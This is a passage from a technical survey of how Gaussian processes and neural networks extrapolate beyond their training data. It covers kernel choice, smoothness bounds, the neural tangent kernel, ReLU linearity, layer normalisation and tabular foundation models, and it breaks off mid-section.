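The linear case shows most plainly what sample size cannot do. Let the target be 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, let the kernel be the product x·x′ divided by the number of dimensions (here 2), and suppose that every training point has x₂ = 0. The fitted function is a weighted sum of the training inputs' products with x∗. All of those inputs have a zero in the second place, so x₂ drops out and the fit has the form w₁x₁. For independent test inputs with mean zero, the error is

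(3 − w₁)² · Var(x₁) + 0.25 · Var(x₂)

More training data shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have test variance 1, the label noise has variance 1, the training values of x₁ are drawn from a standard Gaussian and there is no penalty. The first term then averages 1/(n − 2) for n training examples, so the total error averages 0.35 with 12 examples, 0.26 with 102 and 0.251 with 1,002. If the test variance of x₂ is 100, the error never falls below 25. The standard deviation of the GP with this kernel still grows in proportion to |x₂|, so its uncertainty does at least reflect the problem.

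A different kernel can remove the floor without any new data. With the kernel (x₁ + x₂/6)(x₁′ + x₂′/6), the GP recovers 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ exactly from one noiseless example with x₂ = 0 and x₁ ≠ 0. If both plus signs are changed to minus signs, the GP still fits the training data perfectly but predicts 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the error is four times the original floor. The training data don't favour either kernel, but a single noiseless example at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 would distinguish them.

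Canatar and colleagues also show that training data with incomplete coverage sometimes give lower error. In their simulation, the target function depends mostly on 40 input directions, slightly on another 20 and not at all on the remaining 60. Training data that vary only along the first 40 leave an error that more data cannot remove. But with fewer than 60 examples, the error is smaller than if the same number of examples varied along all 60 relevant directions. Once data are plentiful, covering all the relevant directions gives the lower error.

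### Smoothness as an exception

The strongest objection to the claim that data volume cannot replace coverage comes from the squared-exponential kernel. Its functions are analytic, and the Taylor series of each one at any point converges to the function everywhere. Exact values on any short interval therefore determine the derivatives at a point inside it, and so the whole function. The function sin(πx) equals 0 at every integer, but the only analytic function that equals 0 on a whole interval is 0. Goodman's "grue" is also ruled out, because a colour that switches on a set date is not analytic.

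So exact data from a small region should, in principle, be enough. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, which is another name for the squared-exponential kernel, prove how fast the uncertainty vanishes. If n noiseless training points lie anywhere in an interval of length L, the posterior variance throughout that interval is at most

2 · (√2 L/ℓ)²ⁿ / n!

Suppose ℓ = 1 and all the data lie between 0 and 1. For predictions up to x = 3, two length-scales beyond that interval, the variance bound is 2 · 18ⁿ/n!. With sixty points, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.0007.

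This is consistent with the return to the prior mean. With any fixed dataset the GP still returns to its prior far enough from the data, but the distance at which it does so grows as exact data accumulate, because the weights αᵢ become enormous and alternate in sign. The bound falls below the prior variance of 1 only once n exceeds about 5.4(L/ℓ)², so quadrupling the number of points roughly doubles the distance it covers.

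The statistician Michael Stein objected in 1999 that such strong smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes. Under this model, observing a process perfectly for an arbitrarily short time is enough to predict its whole future without error. For example, a perfect one-second record of wind speed would determine the wind speed for the rest of the year. Stein recommended Matérn kernels instead. Karvonen and Oates note that his argument did not persuade every practitioner, partly because nobody observes a process continuously and perfectly, as Stein admitted.

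With the Matérn kernel exp(−r), by contrast, the prediction at x = 3 depends only on the nearest of the noiseless observations between 0 and 1. If that observation is at x = 1, the standard deviation at x = 3 is 0.99, however many other points there are. Karvonen and Oates prove more generally that, under any Matérn kernel, the variance at a point can approach zero only if training points come arbitrarily close to it. The two kernels give standard deviations of 0.0007 and 0.99 from the same inputs, entirely because of their different smoothness assumptions.

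In several dimensions, even the squared-exponential kernel needs some coverage in every direction. Karvonen and Oates prove that if all the training points lie where some polynomial is zero, such as on a line or circle in the plane, the variance at any point off that set never goes to zero. The earlier example with x₂ = 0 is a case of this, so the kernel's extreme smoothness would not bring the variance off that line to zero.

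#### What noise and rounding do to the argument

Computers store numbers to about sixteen digits, and fitting a squared-exponential GP can quickly lose all of them to rounding error. The condition number of K measures how much solving for the weights amplifies small errors. Karvonen and Oates found that it passed 10¹⁶ with only eight evenly spaced points on an interval of length 1, with ℓ = 2. Beyond 10¹⁶, the computed weights have no reliable digits. Software avoids this by adding a small number, the nugget, to the diagonal of K, which amounts to assuming that the data are noisy.

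Noise then removes most of the advantage. Karvonen and Oates prove that the variance still goes to zero everywhere in the limit of infinite data, but their theorem gives no rate, and convergence can be extremely slow. In the example with ℓ = 1 and data between 0 and 1, suppose each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An easily calculated lower bound on the posterior variance shows that the posterior standard deviation at x = 3 is still above 0.9 after sixty evenly spaced observations and above 0.6 after a million. Bringing it below 0.1 would take more than 10¹⁵ observations.

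Numerical analysts have studied the same difficulty without GPs. Demanet and Townsend (2016, *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*) consider a function that is analytic in an ellipse around the interval from −1 to 1, with evenly spaced samples that are each off by up to ε. Outside the interval, the best achievable error is proportional to ε raised to an exponent that falls from 1 at the edge of the data to 0 at the edge of the ellipse. For 1/(1 + x²), the ellipse ends at x ≈ 1.41, and the exponent at x = 1.2 is about 0.29. Ignoring constants, sample errors of 10⁻⁶ then lead to an error of about 0.02 at that point, and sample errors of 10⁻¹² lead to about 0.0003.

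In this example with ε = 10⁻⁶, a finer grid does not improve the worst case once there are about a thousand samples. However, Demanet and Townsend note that if the errors are independent random noise, they partly average out, and the extrapolation slowly converges to the true function.

Other classes of smooth functions have similar limits. *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (Trefethen, 2019) showed that the number of accurate digits shrinks exponentially with distance for functions analytic in a strip. If the strip extends one unit either side of the real line, sixteen digits become three or four after one unit and less than one after two. Functions analytic everywhere are the most favourable case, and they include band-limited signals, which contain no frequencies above some limit. Even for these signals, *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (Batenkov,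 Demanet and Mhaskar, 2018) found that the reach of extrapolation grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so reducing errors from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ roughly doubles it. Beyond that reach is a region the paper calls "forbidden", where the samples carry essentially no information.

So smoothness can in principle extend generalisation beyond the data, but only with a very strong inductive bias, and only a short distance when the data are noisy. It can also make a GP overconfident when the smoothness assumption is false. Karvonen and Oates placed data in one corner of a square and found that the squared-exponential GP had almost no predictive uncertainty well outside that corner, where the Matérn GPs had a lot. Re-estimating the length-scale doesn't fix this, because a length-scale short enough to slow the loss of variance near the data slows it at the same rate everywhere else. Karvonen and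 Oates accept that the danger is far smaller with noisy data, but recommend a low-order Matérn kernel as the default.

### Learning the kernel from data

If the kernel matters this much, the obvious response is to learn it. GP software usually does this by maximising the probability of the observed targets under the prior, called the marginal likelihood. Its logarithm is:

log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

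The first term rewards kernels that make the observed targets plausible. The second penalises flexible kernels, which spread their probability over many possible datasets.

The marginal likelihood depends on the kernel only through its values at pairs of training inputs. Suppose the training inputs are all integers, and multiply any kernel by cos(2πr), where r is the distance between two inputs. The cosine is 1 at whole-number distances, so K and the marginal likelihood are unchanged, however many integers the data include. But the predictive mean changes sign at every half-integer. The marginal likelihood can therefore only distinguish kernels that differ on the training inputs, and any choice between the others depends on the family of kernels the user supplied.

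In the early 2010s, several groups tried to make that family much larger. *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (2013) built kernels by combining simple ones, such as the squared-exponential, linear and periodic kernels. In the same year Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, proposed the spectral mixture kernel. It relies on a theorem of Salomon Bochner, by which every stationary kernel (one that depends only on the difference between two inputs) corresponds to a distribution over frequencies. For the squared-exponential kernel, that distribution is a single bell curve centred on frequency zero. Wilson and Adams used a mixture of bell curves centred anywhere:

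k(r) = Σ w_q · exp(−2π²r²v_q) · cos(2πrμ_q)

Component q has weight w_q and period 1/μ_q. A smaller width v_q makes its repetition continue further ahead. With enough components, the kernel can approximate any stationary kernel, and the marginal likelihood tends to shrink the weights of unnecessary components.

Wilson and Adams tested it on two monthly records. For the carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, they trained on 200 months and tested on the next 301. For the number of airline passengers from 1949 to 1961, they trained on 96 months and tested on 48. These are the mean squared errors on the test months.

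| Kernel | CO₂ | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral mixture | 9.5 | 460 |
| Rational quadratic | 980 | 4,200 |
| Matérn | 1,200 | 37,000 |
| Squared exponential | 1,200 | 43,000 |
| Periodic | 1,200 | 46,000 |

The rational quadratic kernel blends squared-exponential kernels of many length-scales. All five kernels fitted the CO₂ training months almost equally well, even though their test errors differed more than a hundredfold. On the airline data, the Matérn GP followed the short-term variation closely but quickly returned to its prior mean beyond the training data. The spectral mixture kernel also filled a gap in the middle of an artificial wave pattern almost perfectly, while the other kernels missed the pattern.

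This extrapolation was learned from data, in that nobody specified the yearly cycle in advance, but it also relied on training months that contained many complete cycles and a kernel family that assumes repeating patterns will continue. The long-term trend shows the limits of that assumption. Wilson and Adams report that the kernel represented the rise in passenger numbers as a frequency of about 0.00148 per month, which is a wave with a period of about 56 years. This works well four years ahead, but the wave must eventually turn down. Further out, every component with a width above zero dies out with distance, so the forecast returns to the prior mean.

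The CO₂ fit also contained a frequency of about 1.08 cycles per month. On monthly data this is indistinguishable from 0.08, the yearly cycle, as in the cosine example. This did not hurt the predictions because the test points were also monthly.

### When the learned kernel is the wrong one

Kernel mismatch means that the model's kernel differs from the one that describes the true function. Sollich's *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* treats mismatch as the normal situation in practice and studies its effect on learning curves. With many input dimensions, the test error can plateau as data accumulate, and can even rise before it falls again. The analysis does not focus on test points beyond the training data. So a poor kernel already increases error in-domain, where more data can help most.

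Coker and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data*, a workshop paper, looked at the out-of-domain case. Learning the kernel's parameters typically gave the best possible generalisation on in-domain test data, but the same learned parameters could do poorly out-of-domain. This is what one would expect from a criterion that sees only pairs of training inputs. They tried three remedies:

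- learning the smoothness of the function through a discrete cosine transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies
- replacing the GP with a Student-t process, which gives more probability to extreme functions
- deep kernel learning, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before the kernel compares them

They found some evidence for the first two. The third, which is the most flexible, did not clearly help. One plausible reason is that the marginal likelihood can itself overfit when the kernel has very many parameters.

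*Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice* (Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for testing whether a practical decision, such as whether a patient's predicted heart rate should trigger an alarm, depends on an arbitrary choice of kernel. The procedure starts from the analyst's kernel and searches nearby kernels until one changes the decision. The analyst then compares random functions drawn from the two priors. If both sets look equally reasonable, the decision depended on an arbitrary choice. Stephenson and colleagues found such cases in heart-rate monitoring and in carbon dioxide forecasting, the same kind of forecasting on which the spectral mixture kernel had looked so good. Some of these cases involved kernels chosen by fitting. The procedure can show that a decision is fragile but not that it is robust, since the search may have missed a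 reasonable kernel that would change it.

Later work has mostly looked for information outside the marginal likelihood of a single dataset. *Domain Invariant Learning for Gaussian Processes and Bayesian Exploration* (2023) divides the training data into groups automatically and trains the GP to do well on the least favourable division. The reasoning is that a pattern that holds across very different parts of the data may also hold outside them. This is reasonable, but the method can only use differences that already occur in the training data.

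*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) goes further and drops the parametric kernel. It estimates both the mean function and the kernel directly from a collection of earlier records of the same process, and proves that the result converges to the best Gaussian approximation of that process. Suppose the task is to forecast today's temperature from its first six hours, using several thousand complete earlier days. A single morning can't show how mornings and afternoons are related, but the earlier days can, and each additional day improves the estimate. More data does improve extrapolation here, because the earlier records cover the hours that today's record has not yet reached. If those records all stopped at noon, a larger collection would provide no direct information about the afternoon.

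## Exact results for neural networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that if a neural network is wide enough, its layers, activation function and starting weights determine a kernel, even though the designer does not pick one. The formulas for kernel methods therefore apply to the network too.

### From a wide network to a kernel

Take a network with output f(x) and the loss R = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ), where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how strongly the output at xᵢ responds to each weight. If the step is small, the output at any other input x changes by

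Δf(x) ≈ −η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Θ is the neural tangent kernel. An error at xᵢ strongly affects the prediction at x if the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways, and has no effect if Θ(x, xᵢ) is 0.

This holds for any network, but Θ normally changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that Θ stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. For fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, the limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights.

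Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what such a network predicts. After training to convergence on the squared loss, the prediction averaged over random starting weights is

Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

This is the posterior mean of a GP with mean function 0, kernel Θ and no noise. Changing the architecture of a very wide network therefore has the same effect on its average prediction as changing the kernel of a GP.

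The correspondence holds for the average prediction of networks with different random starting weights, but not for the spread of their predictions. Each network keeps some of its random starting function away from the training data, so the networks disagree there. Lee and colleagues showed that the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, but that this distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, except in special cases such as training only the last layer. The disagreement between networks therefore can't generally be used as a GP error bar.

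### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the kernel has a short formula. Up to a constant factor,

Θ(x, x′) = |x| |x′| · [2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ] / 2π

where |x| is the length of the input vector and θ is the angle between x and x′ in radians. (An extra input that always equals 1 plays the role of the offsets.) The part in brackets depends only on the angle. As a test input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, its angle to each training input settles at a limit while its length keeps growing, so every kernel value eventually grows in proportion to the distance. The prediction is a weighted sum of these values and therefore approaches a straight line. With a squared-exponential kernel, the same sum shrinks to zero.

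Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer become linear along any direction from the origin. The slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε. The training data affect the slope but not the eventual linearity. Any finite ReLU network must also become linear eventually, because it has finitely many linear pieces, but that alone would not rule out many more bends just outside the data.

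Xu and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They trained networks 64 to 512 units wide on 20,000 examples of simple nonlinear functions, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to its predictions along each one, starting at the edge of the training region. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfectly straight line. Along most directions, the predictions became linear immediately outside the training region.

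These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable settings, they extrapolated |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_d|, which is a straight line along every direction from the origin. They also extrapolated linear functions well under many settings.

#### An example with x²

Suppose a network learns x² from points spaced evenly, a distance s apart, between −1 and 1. An idealised finite ReLU network joins neighbouring training points with straight segments and extends the last segment beyond 1. That segment has slope 2 − s, so at x = 3 the network predicts 1 + 2(2 − s) = 5 − 2s, while the true value is 9. The table compares the finite network's prediction with the exact average prediction of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, from the kernel formula above.

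| Training points on [−1, 1] | Idealised finite network at x = 3 | Infinitely wide network at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.73 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2.78 |

The finite network's prediction at x = 3 approaches 5 because more data bring the slope of its last segment closer to 2, the slope of x² at the edge of the training interval, x = 1. Along that line, it would predict 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. More data from the interval would not correct this error, because they only bring the network closer to the same line.

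The infinitely wide network extrapolates along a different line, which is also wrong. Its kernel permits a sharp bend at any training point, and the prediction with the smallest norm under that kernel bends at x = 1, where its slope drops from about 2 to about 0.9. A prediction can therefore become linear beyond the training data without keeping the slope it had at the edge.

Ordinary networks seem closer to the first column. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), standard ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units typically continued the trend near the edge of the data, whether the target was a sine wave, a line or a quadratic. Rocha and colleagues attribute this to there being no data outside the training region to make more joints form there.

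Extrapolation can also depend on where the origin lies. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, shows that an infinitely wide network extrapolates quadratically near the origin when all the training data are moved infinitely far from it in one direction. This is consistent with the result of Xu and colleagues, who moved the test point away from the origin. The NTK depends on the lengths and angles of the inputs as measured from the origin, whereas a stationary kernel such as the squared exponential does not depend on the origin's position.

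### When a straight line is enough

A ReLU network can correctly extrapolate a straight line through the origin if the training data cover the right directions. Consider a very wide network with one hidden layer, one input and no offsets, trained on y = 3x at positive values of x only. The kernel formula gives 0 for a positive and a negative input, because the angle between them is π. The network's average prediction is therefore 3x for every positive x and 0 for every negative x, however many positive examples are in the training data. Adding a single example at x = −1 with target −3 corrects the prediction for every negative x.

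Xu and colleagues proved a general version, in which an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer needs only 2d examples to learn a linear function β·x of d inputs exactly everywhere, if the examples' inputs are d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives. Ordinary linear regression would need d examples, because it assumes the same slope on both sides of the origin, while a ReLU network can bend there. They checked the result with kernel regression on 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

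A second theorem replaces the carefully chosen examples with random samples, which are more common in practice. The samples come from a region that includes points in every direction from the origin, such as a cube centred on it. As the number of samples grows, the prediction converges to β·x everywhere, including arbitrarily far outside the region. This extrapolation requires a linear target, a network biased towards lines and samples in all directions.

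Finite networks also depend on this coverage. Xu and colleagues trained them on 10,000 examples of linear functions with up to 32 inputs. The extrapolation error was small when the data covered all directions, and much larger when one input was always 0.1 or when some inputs were always positive or always negative. They suggest that spurious correlations harm generalisation in a similar way. If a set of photographs shows camels only in deserts, the data do not cover the direction that combines a camel with a green field.

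### Building in the right nonlinearity

One way to extrapolate a curved function is to choose an activation function that resembles it, which requires knowing something about the target. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh activations, which level off at −1 and 1, extrapolated well only when the target was also a tanh function and the training range was wide enough. With the activation x², a network with two layers of weights extrapolated quadratic targets from [−1, 1] to [−5, 5], but a network with four layers did not, because each additional layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes. Cosine activations suit periodic targets, but they were so hard to train that Xu and colleagues tried them only with one or two inputs.

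A less restrictive option is to build in only the nonlinear part of the calculation and let ReLU networks learn the rest. The best evidence for this comes from graph neural networks, which take a set of linked nodes as input, such as towns connected by roads. In each round, the network updates every node by applying the same small ReLU network to each of its neighbours and combining the results, usually by adding them.

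Consider finding the shortest route from a given town. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the distance to each town u:

new d(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [d(v) + length of the road from v to u]

If a graph network combines values from neighbouring nodes by taking the minimum, the small ReLU network inside it only has to learn a sum, which is linear. If it adds the values instead, the small network has to help imitate the minimum, which is not linear. Both versions can learn the task inside the training domain, but the linear-extrapolation result suggests that only the first will be correct outside it.

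Xu and colleagues trained on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and road lengths between 1 and 5, then tested on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and lengths up to 10. The networks that took the minimum extrapolated much better, although the choice mattered far less inside the training domain. Training only on very sparse or very dense graphs led to larger errors.

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) shows algebraically that a one-layer minimum-aggregation network can compute the Bellman–Ford update exactly, however long the edges are. This happens when the network's weights multiply to 1, its offsets cancel and its ReLUs are all in their positive range.

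For another task, finding the largest number of links at any node in a graph, Xu and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide graph network learns the rule if it takes a maximum over the nodes and the training graphs are varied enough. The proof assumes that all nodes have identical features. Adding more training graphs may not help if they are too similar. For example, every node in a cycle has exactly two links, so the answer is 2 for every graph in a training set made up only of cycles.

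The nonlinearity can also go into the input. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict how stars move under gravity. With masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the networks failed on masses and distances outside the training range. They then added, as an input for each pair of stars, the quantity from Newton's law, m(x′ − x)/|x′ − x|³, where m is the mass of the attracting star, x′ its position and x the position of the star it attracts. This quantity adds no information, but it leaves the network only additions and a scaling to learn, and extrapolation improved markedly. Aguilar and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by feeding sin x and cos x to their network. In both cases the designers already knew most of the function to be learned, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right nonlinearity may take expert knowledge or an extensive search.

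### What layer normalisation changes

A prediction that grows linearly can become extremely large. Ziomek and colleagues describe a robot arm whose controller receives an image with brighter pixels than any in its training data and outputs an extreme voltage. They prove that for any infinitely wide, fully connected network with ReLU or a similar activation function, some finite training set makes the average prediction grow without bound as inputs move away from the training data. This does not happen for every training set. If all the targets are 0, for example, the average prediction is 0 everywhere.

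Adding a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network removes the problem. This common operation subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation. If an input becomes a thousand times longer, the values in a ReLU layer become about a thousand times larger, but so does their standard deviation, and the factor cancels. The output far from the data then depends only on the input's direction.

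The kernel value Θ(x, x) can no longer exceed some constant C, so neither can any Θ(xᵢ, x). The average prediction is the weighted sum Σ αᵢΘ(xᵢ, x), so its size is at most C · Σ|αᵢ|, which is finite for any given dataset. Ziomek and colleagues derive their bound for the worst case, so it may be far larger than the outputs a network actually produces.

A bounded prediction can still be wrong. In the x² example, a network with layer normalisation levels off outside the interval, so its error at large x is larger than that of a network that continues the slope. If the target is 3x, the ordinary ReLU network can be exactly right at x = 1,000 while the normalised one stays near the training values. Normalisation replaces the assumption that trends continue with the assumption that they stop, and the training data do not determine which is true. Ziomek and colleagues state that layer normalisation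 does not solve extrapolation.

Still, stopping is often the better assumption. Ziomek and colleagues predicted a measure of structural similarity from nine physical features in a dataset of 45,730 proteins. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

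| Model | R² on proteins of familiar size | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Same network without layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The three models scored similarly on familiar proteins, but the network without normalisation made more extreme predictions for the larger proteins. A second experiment, on predicting age from photographs of faces, tested the networks on an ethnic category absent from training. Every network with layer normalisation did better on that category than the one without.

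The inductive bias here comes from the training procedure as well as the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network containing layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still give unboundedly large outputs elsewhere. They construct a network that contains a normalisation but can reproduce a network without one. The bound therefore holds for the solution that gradient descent reaches from standard random starting weights, but not for every set of weights that minimises the loss.

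### Networks that drift to a constant

In experiments with images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often move towards a constant, rather than growing linearly, as inputs become less like the training data. That constant is usually close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For squared error this is the average training target, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data. This resembles a GP with its mean function set to the average target, except that nobody specified the network's behaviour in advance.

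Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text, under three loss functions. The shifts included added noise, drawings in place of photographs and skin images from patients in another country. To measure how far each test set was from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant.

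In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the weight matrices of a trained network respond mainly to the few directions that mattered for the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produce internal signals that align poorly with these directions, so the signals shrink from layer to layer and the network's offsets dominate the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what the network would output if the internal signal at a late layer were zero, and found that it was close to the best constant. They also proved a version of the shrinking for deep ReLU networks trained with infinitesimal steps. The theorem assumes that unfamiliar signals miss the favoured directions, as the experiments suggest.

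Predictions don't always drift towards the constant. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger internal signals than normal images, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a network trained to predict age from faces, blurring the photographs caused the expected drift, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

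#### Choosing the constant

The constant that a network's predictions drift towards depends on the loss function, so a designer can choose it. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten image classes in which the reward is +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One network learned to predict the reward for each option. The best estimates that ignore the image are (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstains when its predictions drift to these values. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images drifts to the class frequencies, which never lead it to abstain.

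The two networks performed about equally well on familiar images. As the images became stranger, the reward network abstained more often and earned increasingly more reward than the classifier, which almost never abstained. Neither network recognised the strange images better than the other, but the choice of loss determined what each did when recognition failed.

#### When each pattern holds

Linear growth and drift to a constant look incompatible, but the same ReLU kernel can produce both. Suppose that n training inputs all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, which is roughly true of random vectors in a very high-dimensional space. A new input has that length too and is at right angles to all of them. The kernel value between any two different inputs is then 1/2π, or about 16%, of its value for an input with itself. Solving the kernel regression, without offsets,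 gives the prediction

ȳ · n / (n + 2π − 1)

where ȳ is the average training target. With 100 examples this is 95% of the average, and with 1,000 it is 99.5%. It is the same for every new input of this kind, so the network has drifted to the best constant. If we now stretch the new input to t times its length, the kernel values and the prediction also become t times as large, and the output grows in a straight line.

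In this idealised case, a network's behaviour on an unfamiliar input depends on whether the input differs from the training data mainly in direction or mainly in size. Pixels have a limited range, so rotating a photograph or adding noise mostly changes its direction, and drift is plausible. A protein larger than any in the training set, or a time beyond the end of a record, differs in size, and a ReLU network without normalisation is then likely to continue a trend. Ziomek and colleagues explain the results of Kang and colleagues similarly, noting that in very many dimensions the kernel is almost constant for inputs of moderate size.

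This calculation cannot be the full explanation, because real images are not at right angles to one another and deep networks do not keep a fixed kernel. Layer normalisation does not fully explain the drift either. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values across a group of examples) and with neither. They say they cannot yet characterise exactly when the drift occurs.

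### Where the kernel theory stops

The kernel results are exact only for infinitely wide networks, but finite networks can come close. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits and found that the change in the kernel during training shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width. They also found that the theory agreed well with some practical architectures, including wide residual networks, a type of convolutional network.

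But infinitely wide networks leave out feature learning, which matters in practice. In image recognition, for example, early layers learn to detect edges and later ones whole objects. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) shows that networks learn features at finite width but not at infinite width, and it treats the infinite-width limit only as a starting point for a theory of real networks. With a fixed kernel, training data determine how the network combines its features but cannot change the features themselves.

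According to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), the best neural networks consistently outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by a wide margin, which suggests that learned features matter. Guo and colleagues build on a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020 for any differentiable model trained by gradient descent with very small steps:

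f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σ ∫ K_t(x, xₙ) ℓₙ′(t) dt

Here f₀ and f_T are the outputs before and after training, N is the number of training examples, K_t is the tangent kernel at time t, and ℓₙ′(t) measures how the loss on example n changes with the output. The integral runs over the training time. So a network's prediction still depends on how similar x is to each training example, but the measure of similarity changes during training and depends on the data.

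Guo and colleagues extend the formula to training with random batches and to popular optimisers such as Adam, each of which weights the training history differently. Their proofs require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. They also show that the error remaining after training lies mainly in the parts of the target that the kernel cannot represent.

In a finite network the data help to shape the kernel, so more or better data can change how the network extrapolates, not only the slope of the line. This weakens the simplest version of the claim that inductive bias matters more than data beyond the training domain. *Into the danger zone* notes a growing body of work in scientific computing in which trained networks generalise much further from their training distribution than pessimistic guarantees imply. In a plain ReLU network, though, learned features can only make the straight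 line start further out, because the network still has finitely many linear pieces.

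## Experiments with a known rule and the same data for every model

Theorems about fixed kernels and very wide networks do not settle how trained models of ordinary size behave. Researchers can test this directly by generating data from a known function, giving every model the same rows, and withholding the region where they will test. If two models then differ in error, the difference comes from the models. If one model's error changes after the researchers add rows from the training region, the change comes from the amount of data. Real data rarely allow such a clean comparison, because a failure in a new region may mean that the rule is different there.

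### A prior learned from synthetic tables

Several of these experiments include a PFN. A GP user states a prior by choosing a kernel, whereas a PFN learns its prior from examples of whole datasets. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) gives the formula that a PFN approximates:

p(y∗ | x∗, D) = ∫ p(y∗ | x∗, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

D is the set of labelled rows in a table, x∗ is a new row, and φ is one process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, weighting each by its probability given D. For a GP, the posterior formulas solve this integral exactly. Richer priors have no exact solution, so a PFN uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to approximate the answer. Training repeats three steps:

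1. Draw a random process φ from the prior and generate a table from it.
2. Hide the labels of some rows.
3. Adjust the network's weights so that, given the other rows, it assigns a higher probability to the hidden labels.

The network's weights stay fixed after training, even when it receives a new table. *TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 2 of the model was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. These came from structural causal models, which are random networks where each variable is a function of some of the others plus random noise. The function can be a small neural network or a decision tree.

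The integer example shows how the synthetic tables act as a prior. Suppose 90% of the training tables come from the constant function 0 and 10% from the wave sin(πx). In every table, the labelled rows are at whole numbers and the hidden row is at 0.5. A perfectly trained PFN that receives the targets 0, 0, 0 and 0 will assign 90% probability to the value 0 at x = 0.5 and 10% to the value 1. More rows at whole numbers would not change these probabilities, but a different mix of synthetic tables would. *Seldon TFM family* notes that a PFN works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from its prior.

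### Exact answers above the training outputs

*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of data volume against inductive bias. It uses 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and 14 from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The language model GPT-5 turned each problem into two programs, one that generates new inputs and one that calculates the answer. A typical rule might take a price p, a discount d and a tax rate t and return p(1 − d)(1 + t), so that a $125 item with a 20% discount and 8% tax costs $108. Each of the 114 tasks has 2,048 rows. The models are given only the numbers, and the answers contain no noise.

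Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of splitting the rows. One withholds a random fifth for testing, and the other withholds the fifth with the highest answers. With 128 rows, each split leaves 102 for training and 26 for testing.

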